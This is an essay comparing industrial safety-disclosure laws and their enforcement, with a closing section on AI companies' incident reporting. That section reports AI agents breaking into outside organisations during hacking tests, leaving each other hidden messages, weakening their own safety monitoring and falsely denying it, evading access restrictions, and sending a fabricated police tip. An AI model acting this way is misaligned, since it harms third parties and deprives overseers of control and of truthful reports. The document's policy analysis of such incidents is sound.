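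Suppose a testing rule would cost ten companies 2 million dollars each and save 50 million customers one dollar each. The rule is worth having because it would save 50 million dollars and cost 20 million. But each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while few customers would write a letter to save a dollar. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes the same problem with clean air, where each citizen gains a little and the costs fall on a few companies.

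Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* uses Wilson's term "entrepreneurial politics" for policies like these, whose costs fall on a few and whose benefits are spread widely. Such policies need someone willing to push for them on everyone else's behalf. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible policy entrepreneurs, such as advocates and lobbyists, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. Eliot Spitzer was a visible entrepreneur, as was Environmental Defense Fund when it advertised the names of companies that refused to test. A scandal makes policy entrepreneurs' job easier because, for a few months, many people care about something they normally ignore.

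Wilson's scheme also explains two odd cases in the table. The 1997 trial registry offered a large benefit to a small group, people with life-threatening illnesses, while taxpayers paid to run it and companies could avoid most of the burden. Patients had a strong reason to campaign and little reason existed for anyone to oppose them, so Congress could act without a disaster to prompt it. In the mad cow dispute, the gains were concentrated on Creekstone and the costs on its larger rivals, and shoppers had little part in the argument.

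### Bills that were waiting for a disaster

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) deals with the timing of policy change. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain, Kingdon describes three separate streams: problems, policies and politics. A policy window is an opportunity to join them, when people are worried about something, someone has a workable proposal, and the politicians in office are willing to pass it. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* stresses that windows stay open only for a short time.

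The 1938 drug law fits this account well. FDA's *Part II*, the agency's own history, describes how it sought a new law after Franklin Roosevelt's election, with help from journalists and consumer groups. The agency wanted changes including food standards, a ban on false claims about drugs, and control over cosmetics. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle between interest groups over the bill. The elixir deaths occurred in autumn 1937, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, and Roosevelt signed the law the following June.

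*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) presents the Act as a reaction to the deaths, which explain its timing and probably its safety requirement. Much of the rest, however, came from a bill that had been in Congress for years.

Thalidomide was a safety disaster, but the bill it revived is best known for requiring proof that drugs work. That requirement would not have prevented the birth defects.

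Some chances to pass a mandate come on a known date. Congress passed no trial-reporting bill in 2004 or 2005, despite the Paxil and Vioxx scandals, but it added a reporting requirement in 2007 when it renewed fees that were about to expire. Supporters of a mandate can prepare years ahead for a law to expire, which they cannot do for a disaster.

### Fast laws aimed at the last accident

If no broad proposal is ready when a disaster happens, the law that follows tends to be narrower. Legislators can defend a rule by pointing out that it would have prevented the deaths in the news, and companies find such a rule embarrassing to oppose. Legislators have no such proof for rules against dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, and companies can oppose these rules much more easily, so a bill moves fastest without them.

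Steamboats are an early example. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River after racing a rival boat, and dozens of passengers died. Congress passed a new safety law 33 days later. It required pressure tests of boilers and set standards for lifeboats but did not ban racing, and local officials still did the inspecting. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. Congress did not create a national inspection service or let inspectors limit the number of passengers until 1871.

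The TREAD Act took 12 weeks to become law and had some of the same weaknesses. It covered every part of a car, not just tires. But it relied on the kinds of evidence Ford and Firestone had failed to report, such as injury claims and foreign recalls.

A disaster can lead to laws that leave the more general problem unsolved. After Bhopal, Congress required emergency plans and reports of chemical releases, but not the missing toxicity tests.

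The 2016 chemicals law and REACH took years to negotiate and are much broader than the TREAD Act, but delay does not guarantee a better law. Companies have used years of delay to seek exemptions from PFAS reporting. A campaigner with an unfinished proposal might therefore reasonably accept a narrow law while the public is paying attention.

### When companies ask for a federal law

The best evidence about state rules comes from chemicals, because the industry appears twice in the table. The only answer in the table that changed between the stalled period and the 2016 law was whether states had begun to regulate, and by 2016 they had. The trade association changed its position on federal law over the same years. Other things also changed, including the science and the makeup of Congress, but among the 15 cases this is the closest to a controlled comparison.

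DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, call it "defensive preemption" when companies ask Congress for a single law to escape inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. They build on earlier work by Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, who argued that the car and soft-coal industries sought federal air pollution laws for the same reason. DeShazo and Freeman add that environmentalists also turn to Congress, because they are dissatisfied with state laws. Both sides then want a federal law, though they want it to do different things.

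Their main example was climate change. They expected that American climate legislation would soon include a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, even though state action had persuaded many companies to prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state ones.

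The theory works best for companies that sell the same product everywhere, as chemical and drug companies do. A hog barn stays in one state, so its owner has to follow only that state's rules and gains little from a national rule. Farm groups cited existing state records to argue against EPA's national list. But dairy cows travel between states, which may be why state rules mattered more with H5N1.

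Companies that support a federal law generally want it to override state laws. If a weak federal law did so, the public could have less information than before.

### Conditions that help but are not needed

Someone outside the industry had measured the hazard or counted the gaps in the data before six of the nine mandates. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory without such outside evidence, because nobody knew how much American factories were releasing. NHTSA was in a similar position in 2021, since police reports generally did not record whether an automated system had been driving. Outside measurement is not necessary for a mandate, but it makes the hazard harder to deny, as the surveys of shop-bought milk did with H5N1.

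Once Bilott had DuPont's internal records, the company could no longer plausibly say that it had known nothing. But the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 passed without such disclosures, and the four mandates that did follow disclosures all date from 2000 or later. Company records also take years to come out, and the people who obtain them may keep them secret, as many of the lawyers suing Firestone did.

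Splits in an industry can help or hinder efforts to make measurement mandatory, depending on which companies have lost customers. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with its description of Chicago's meatpacking plants. The largest packers had opposed federal inspection but came to support it as a way to win back trust, provided taxpayers paid for it. Inspection could help all of them, whereas Creekstone's tests were likely to help only Creekstone.

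### Agencies that could have acted

An agency already had the power to act in five of the six stalled cases but in only two of the nine mandates. Congress passed the other seven mandates, largely because agencies lacked the necessary power. The table is also probably missing many successes, because an agency that quietly uses its power may never face a fight that anyone writes about. These counts therefore don't mean that legal power prevents measurement.

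Legal power mainly lets an agency act faster once it wants to, as NHTSA did in 2021 and USDA did in 2024. But an agency can decline to use its power, as EPA did when it promised not to sue farms, or use it to block testing, as USDA did with Creekstone. Congress can also discourage an agency from using its power, as it did to the CDC with the Dickey Amendment.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

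Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so almost any theory about combinations could find some support among only 15 cases. For example, every mandate except the 1997 registry followed a traceable harm together with either outside measurement or a state rule, but three of the stalled cases had the same combination. Someone who searched the table long enough could find a combination that fits every case by chance.

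The 15 cases also influenced each other, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent cases would. The 1962 drug law amended the 1938 one, and the Paxil case led to registers that made the 2007 law easier to accept.

Hindsight is a greater problem, because an event can look like a turning point once a law has followed it. The West Virginia leak counts as a yes for the 2016 chemicals law, but senators from both parties had introduced a compromise bill the year before the leak. PFAS pollution counts as a no because it came to light gradually, though people who suddenly learned that their own tap water was contaminated might disagree. Changing only those two answers would leave traceable harm in seven of nine mandates and four of six stalled cases, so the two groups would differ little.

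The list of six conditions may also be incomplete. It might need to include a cheap and reliable test, which officials had for H5N1 in milk but not for BSE in young cattle or for farm emissions. This explanation fits several cases that the six conditions explain badly, but it was drawn from those cases, so they cannot also be used to check it.

*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, by Law and Libecap, sets out three competing explanations for the emergence of federal regulation, one of which is the public interest. Scholars still disagree about a food law from 1906, so it is too early to explain the 2021 and 2024 orders with confidence.

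All 15 cases are American. American courts let people who sue a company demand far more of its internal documents than courts in most countries do, so exposed records are likely to matter less elsewhere. State rules can push companies towards a national law only where states have the power to make them. Bills are also unusually easy to block in the United States, since both houses of Congress and usually the president must agree, which may be why so many of its mandates came only after people had died. REACH suggests that a different system can require data without a disaster, but it is only one example.

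## What mandatory reports deliver once they exist

The Toxics Release Inventory provides the best evidence that a reporting law can change how companies behave. Factories had to disclose their toxic releases but did not have to reduce them. Investors still reacted as soon as EPA published the first figures in June 1989.

In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) measured the reaction with an event study, which estimates how a company's shares would normally have moved with the market and attributes any difference from their actual movement to the news. If shares that usually follow the market fall 0.5% on a day when it rises 1%, their abnormal return is −1.5%. Companies in the Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures were first released. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures.

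Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most that day later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. Some of the cuts might have happened anyway, because a company with unusually high emissions one year is likely to be closer to the average a few years later.

In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001), Cohen cautions that nobody fully understands why disclosure had this effect. Investors may have disliked the bad publicity or expected fines and clean-up costs. If they mainly feared the costs, publishing figures about a hazard that carries no legal penalty would probably achieve less.

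Reported releases fell by about 43% in the first eleven years. Nobody knows how fast they were falling before that, because no national record existed. Congress also tightened the rules on many of the same chemicals in 1990. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, notes that the case for the Inventory rested mainly on stock-market studies. Local pressure probably helped too. Cohen cites a finding that emissions fell more in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions.

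The Inventory lists pounds released, so a company can improve its total by releasing less of a fairly harmless chemical that it emits in large amounts. When EPA added hundreds of chemicals to the list, large companies reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the especially harmful ones, according to Doshi, Dowell and Toffel.

### Checking the Inventory against the air

Konar and Cohen relied on the companies' own figures, and the law lets factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A company can therefore appear to pollute less by changing its estimate.

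*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that companies reported with readings from EPA's pollution monitors. When companies reported large drops, the monitors did not always show a matching fall. The reports could still be accurate, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from businesses that do not have to report.

The paper also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of numbers that vary widely in size, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Guessed or invented figures often do not fit it. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit the pattern. The test cannot identify which plants reported inaccurate figures, or distinguish a lie from a careless estimate. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead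 Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that the lead reports later became more accurate.

Monitors at the edge of each site would have been a better check. Since 2018 EPA has required refineries to measure benzene, which causes cancer, at their fence lines. The results suggest that some refineries had underestimated their emissions for years, by a factor of up to 28, according to Oil & Gas Watch, a news site run by an environmental group.

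EPA says its staff question some reports by calling the facilities with the largest releases or the largest changes since the previous year. A plant that reports the same low figure every year is less likely to get a call. Companies can also revise old figures. In 2020, after a new state law targeted a Phillips 66 terminal in Colorado, the company cut its estimate of the benzene the site had released in 2017 from 1,010 pounds to 723. The Colorado Sun (2021) reports that the company blamed a data-entry error, and that the original number can disappear from EPA's database after a revision.

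The reports still contain real information. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) linked releases listed in the Inventory to shorter pregnancies, lower birth weights and, for several chemicals, infant deaths. Such a link would be unlikely if the reported figures were pure guesswork.

### Trials with no posted results

Many sponsors of clinical trials ignored the 2007 law on posting results. The government did not issue a rule clearly defining which trials were covered until 2016, and the first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

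For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole registry and wrote software to identify the 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 40.9% of these trials within the one-year limit and for another 22.9% late. They had posted none for the other 1,523. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018.

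After adjusting for differences between trials, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for drug and device companies as for universities and hospitals. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. But once a trial was overdue, its results were more likely to stay missing if a company had sponsored it. This pattern is consistent with companies usually complying but holding back some bad results, although the study did not examine motives.

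The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but found no record of any fine. The agency told them it wanted voluntary compliance and would focus on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders. It later rejected a petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

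By April 2026 the FDA had issued 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). The agency's list on *ClinicalTrials.gov* shows no penalty for any of the eight. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) blames the law's drafting, because FDA staff must search each trial's files to establish whether the duty to report applies.

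On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried a cheaper method and emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It estimated that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results posted (FDA, 2026). TranspariMED, which campaigns for fuller reporting and had suggested the emails, cites an independent tracker that puts the share at 21.5%. Both figures are lower than the 36.2% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the methods differ, and sponsors of older trials have had more time to post late. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

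A study discussed in May 2026 found that half of medicine trials in Europe were breaking a new transparency law, and the European Medicines Agency has since begun to act (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*).

Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, also found that many of the studies the FDA orders after approving a product were behind schedule or overdue. But RAPS's *Study* (2026) describes research showing that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined. Both findings can be true if most studies finish eventually but many finish late.

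### The claims Honda left out

Anyone can see when a registered trial has not reported results. A claim missing from a car maker's early warning report is much harder to spot, because only the company has the full list.

Honda reported 1,144 claims of death or injury to NHTSA between July 2003 and June 2014 and left out 1,729, or 60% of the total. It blamed data-entry mistakes, faulty computer coding and an overly narrow reading of the rules. Those explanations are plausible, but Honda learned of the problem in 2011 and took about three years to correct it. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million, half for the missing death and injury claims (about $20,000 each) and half for unreported warranty claims.

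NHTSA could have found the gap by checking a few lawsuits against its own database. If lawsuits were missing as often as other claims, the chance that Honda had reported all five in a random sample was about 1%. The agency could also have compared Honda's claims per vehicle with other manufacturers'. A low rate would have been a reason to ask for the files, though it might have meant that Honda's cars were safer.

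### Side effects that never reach the regulator

American drug companies must tell the FDA about side effects they learn of, but doctors generally have no such duty. A company can therefore follow the law and still report only a small share of cases.

In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects found in hospitals and general practices with the number reported. The median estimate was that 94% went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, according to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. Serious reactions also go unreported. Over six years, Canadian researchers identified 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a skin reaction that can kill. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management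 in hospital settings*.

With gaps this large, reports can show that a drug has a rare side effect but not how common it is. Thirty reports to a regulator would mean about 170 actual cases if 82% went unreported, and 1,500 if 98% did. *Why are there deadly drugs?* says that companies have sometimes also disguised the nature of the reactions they did report.

Fining companies would not make doctors file more reports. A regulator can instead look for side effects in medical records and insurance claims, as the FDA now does through its Sentinel system. Manufacturers can also follow patients directly. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán et al., 2022), written by employees of a Mexican drug company, compared ordinary reports about two of the company's eye products with an active study. It calculated the side-effect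 rates from both sources per 10,000 daily doses, so differences in use did not distort the comparison.

### GM's ignition switch

NHTSA held important evidence about the Chevrolet Cobalt years before General Motors recalled it. The ignition switch in the Cobalt and several similar cars could slip out of position during driving, which shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

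In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating why air bags in these cars were not inflating, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. Colleagues decided that the cars did not stand out from similar models. A Wisconsin state trooper had already linked the switch to the air bags in a report on a fatal Cobalt crash, and NHTSA had a copy.

A June 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA did not check whether manufacturers' early warning data were complete or accurate. GM had coded one fatal Cobalt crash as involving no faulty component, even though documents in its files pointed to the switch and the air bags. A single NHTSA employee did the first screening of consumer complaints, going through hundreds a day and setting aside about 90% of them. The auditors also criticised the agency's statistical methods and the training of the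 staff who used them.

NHTSA needed an engineer to read the trooper's report alongside the complaints. More data of the same kind would not have helped much. GM had also made the defect harder to trace by changing the switch in 2006 without changing its part number. An engineer working for a dead driver's family discovered this by comparing the switch from her car with a newer one. NHTSA might have noticed the change by comparing older Cobalts with newer ones, though there may have been too few air bag failures to show a clear difference.

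### Volkswagen's test results

Volkswagen gave regulators the emissions results they required, and its diesel cars passed the laboratory test. But from the 2009 model year, the cars' software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and turned down the pollution controls the rest of the time.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had paid for the work, hoping to show Europeans that diesels could meet strict American limits. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both met the limit in California's laboratory. Hills and traffic affect road results, but they could not explain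 such a large gap, especially as the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and updated the cars' software, but California officials found that the cars still polluted too much. EPA and California then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

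The EPA had reason to check earlier, because in 1998 truck engine makers settled charges that their software reduced pollution during the official test but not on the motorway. The agency later introduced road tests for trucks but did not routinely road-test new diesel cars.

### The case against disclosure laws

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think disclosure laws usually fail. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) they argue that a disclosure helps people only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it clearly, and readers notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Most people don't read the terms of a mortgage or a software licence, and a simpler notice still competes for attention with all the others they receive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure laws are politically easy to pass, so legislators may choose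 them in place of a rule that would do more.

This is a strong argument against giving every car buyer a list of warranty claims. It is weaker against reports to NHTSA, because a few trained investigators can use them on behalf of millions of drivers. The Inventory also worked largely through investors, journalists and campaigners, though Sanders found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when EPA published more data. But regulators can also receive more information than they can handle. The NHTSA employee who screened hundreds of complaints a day had much the same problem as a borrower with a thick pile of loan documents.

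Notices to consumers sometimes work too. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send customers an annual report that includes any violations of drinking-water standards. *The impacts of the "right to know"* examined 517 Massachusetts suppliers between 1990 and 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports, cut violations by 30% to 44% as a result. Customers may not have needed to read the reports for this to happen, since a manager might fix a problem to avoid announcing it to the town.

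### What the better regimes have in common

A public list of the reports that are due makes it much easier to detect missing ones. DeVito and colleagues could count late trials from such a list, whereas NHTSA did not know how many claims Honda had received. Where no list exists, regulators could find some of the missing reports by having auditors compare a sample of a company's files with the reports it submitted.

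Companies also need to expect consequences if they don't comply. The FDA could have imposed billions of dollars in fines for missing trial results but imposed none, and many sponsors still have not posted theirs. Refusing approval can work better than a fine. Volkswagen confessed to cheating on emissions tests after 16 months of questions, when it faced losing a year of American diesel sales.

The best checks use measurements the company does not control. Europe added a road test for new car models in 2017, so passing in the laboratory is no longer enough. But companies can adapt to any check they can predict, so regulators need to vary when and where they test.

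Detailed reports on individual events tend to be more useful than totals. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023) found that totals of consumer complaints and field reports were the least effective part of early warning reporting, although companies put a lot of effort into compiling them. Individual death and injury claims and copies of non-dealer field reports were among the most effective. The agency proposed collecting more information about each event, and collecting it sooner. EPA had also been slow with the Inventory, taking up to 18 months to publish the figures.

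Governments also have to keep reporting mandatory after the scandal fades. In 2006 EPA let more factories file a short form instead of detailed Inventory reports, to save companies work. GAO warned in *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities* that the public could lose information, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. Because the figures were public, the communities that would lose them had a reason to object.

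## AI companies and disclosure: from opposition to partial support

In 2024 California came close to making AI companies report dangerous incidents. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

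OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it could drive companies out of California and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for changes. After Wiener accepted several of them, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, supported the bill. So did more than 100 employees of leading AI companies, including some whose employers opposed it.

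Eight California members of Congress also intervened against the bill, which *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes as an unusual move. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated only the most expensive models when smaller ones could turn out to be just as dangerous. His veto left all of these models uncovered, although his objection was a reason to cover more of them.

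### What legislators cut from SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill about transparency. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed a European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Before 2016, chemical companies faced different rules in different states and had wanted something similar.

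Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened California's AI safety bill after lobbying by the technology industry, removing safety and liability provisions, including a requirement for independent audits. Late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify for whistleblower protection, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

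Independent audits can catch omissions like Honda's missing injury claims. Employees could also reveal them, but are less likely to without legal protection.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, had broken into part of its systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own monitoring detected the intrusion earlier that week. The company had reported it to the police but did not know whose model was responsible.

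Hugging Face first tried to analyse its records of the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used a model that it could run on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test of their hacking abilities, which the company was running with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity, but that Hugging Face was already containing it when the two companies made contact.

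Those statements do not make clear when OpenAI knew what its models had done. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack. OpenAI had noticed that something was wrong, but it learned the full result only from Hugging Face's evidence.

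OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, its models started leaving each other messages in internal software. A team at the company saw this late that month, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that the models' activity caused an outage in early July. Firestone had also failed to act on warnings in its own files, but OpenAI's delay lasted weeks rather than years, and the company published the warnings itself on 26 August.

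No law forced either company to go public, because California said the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Even so, OpenAI had limited freedom to stay silent. Hugging Face had announced the attack, the police had a report of it, and outside specialists were examining the evidence, so OpenAI could expect to be exposed and had little to lose by admitting its involvement first.

### Anthropic searches its own records

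Anthropic's first disclosure is better evidence of candour, because the two victims it had reached had not noticed the break-ins. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A setup mistake had connected the test machines to the internet, although the instructions told the models that they had no connection and were in a simulation. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its records and stopped all its hacking tests.

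Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, and Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. This looks like unraveling, because once one company admits to an incident, customers and politicians start to wonder whether others have had them too. But a developer that publishes nothing may not have looked for incidents.

Anthropic also volunteered the number of test runs it had reviewed, 141,006. It had found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. In August, while collecting files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs that its search had missed. One of them contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million records, which found no other case as serious.

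The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a much higher rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or about one in five, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The two rates are not comparable, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and counted a wider range of behaviour. Anthropic's total presumably also includes many runs in which the model never looked for a connection. The same company's models can look very safe or quite dangerous depending on which tests are counted.

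Some members of Congress wanted more than summaries. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic for its logs and for the number of times in the past year that a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment. Casar (2026) called Anthropic's 24 August reply insufficient because it included neither. He also pointed out that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic would have caught the break-ins without OpenAI's announcement.

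Anthropic had said in July that it could not yet release most of the transcripts without putting the affected organisations at risk. That is a reasonable objection to publishing logs that show how to break into a company, but a poor reason to withhold a count, which would not identify anyone.

In all these cases the tests themselves caused the harm, unlike in most of the older cases. Feeding a solvent to rats in a study, for example, does not expose the public to it. If politicians punish AI companies for accidents during testing, the companies could therefore test less or make their tests less realistic. Better containment would reduce this trade-off, and Anthropic admits that checking the internet connections beforehand could have prevented the break-ins.

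### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against less than a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to have to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

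The request seems to reflect a lesson from July. OpenAI had failed to act on its own early warnings, and it was now proposing a duty to look for them, which Section 8 of the Toxic Substances Control Act does not impose. But the proposal is also narrow. Like the TREAD Act, it targets the kind of accident that had just happened, and its terms match the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. It would not restore the audits or the wider protection for whistleblowers.

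*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a less flattering explanation for OpenAI's support of the law. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, argued that a large company could absorb such costs more easily than its competitors, so the law could help OpenAI keep its lead. Supporting the law could also reassure regulators and investors after the hack.

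Whether smaller rivals would suffer depends on who has to comply. SB 53 requires a published safety framework only from developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. If the monitoring duty had the same limit, start-ups would be exempt, and the burden would fall on large companies that are still well behind OpenAI. The largest meatpackers made a similar calculation when they came to support federal inspection in 1906, and the country got inspectors even though the meatpackers' motives were selfish.

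### The autumn disclosures

In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, the founder of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, tried to explain why companies shared so few of their own. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) wrote that a written record of harm can help someone sue. In March a jury had found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. McGregor advised companies to have their lawyers turn incident data into engineering changes without increasing their legal exposure. That might make products safer, but it would not give outsiders any more information.

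Despite this risk, both companies published a good deal in the autumn. OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so the total does not show how often its models misbehave. Drug companies' published trials had the same weakness before there was a registry of all trials.

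On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases have no parallel in the older industries, where a product such as a tire cannot erase the complaints about it. An AI company may therefore lose evidence of a hazard even if everyone who works there wants to keep it.

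On 9 October Anthropic published its own account of minor misbehaviour, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had sometimes submitted real forms on websites, and had sometimes got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or a digital pass. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, saying that they had asked it not to and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

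Two of them became public anyway, and one was the State Department. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

The other was the Philadelphia police department. On 18 July, a model testing its skills on randomly chosen websites sent it a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

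| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three break-ins | From April 2026 | 23 and 24 July | 27 July, though it had not reached one organisation by 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |

Anthropic took much longer to notice these incidents than to tell anyone about them. It took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to contact the police. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have saved at most nine days, and regular checks of the test records would have saved more. Anthropic has since cut off Claude's internet access in all internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

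The Australian government also waited months to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", while saying its direct effects were minor. The Australian and Philadelphia complaints were both about telling the victim, which is a different duty from telling a regulator. A company could promptly report a breach to an office in California while a health agency in Canberra remained unaware of it.

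These delays are shorter than in the older cases. DuPont withheld its 1981 blood results for almost 20 years. But the AI companies had much less to lose. Nobody had died in these incidents, and Anthropic described the harm from those it disclosed in October as minimal. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next accident. A company facing lawsuits over deaths would have a much stronger reason to withhold such a report.

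### Missing and redacted evaluations

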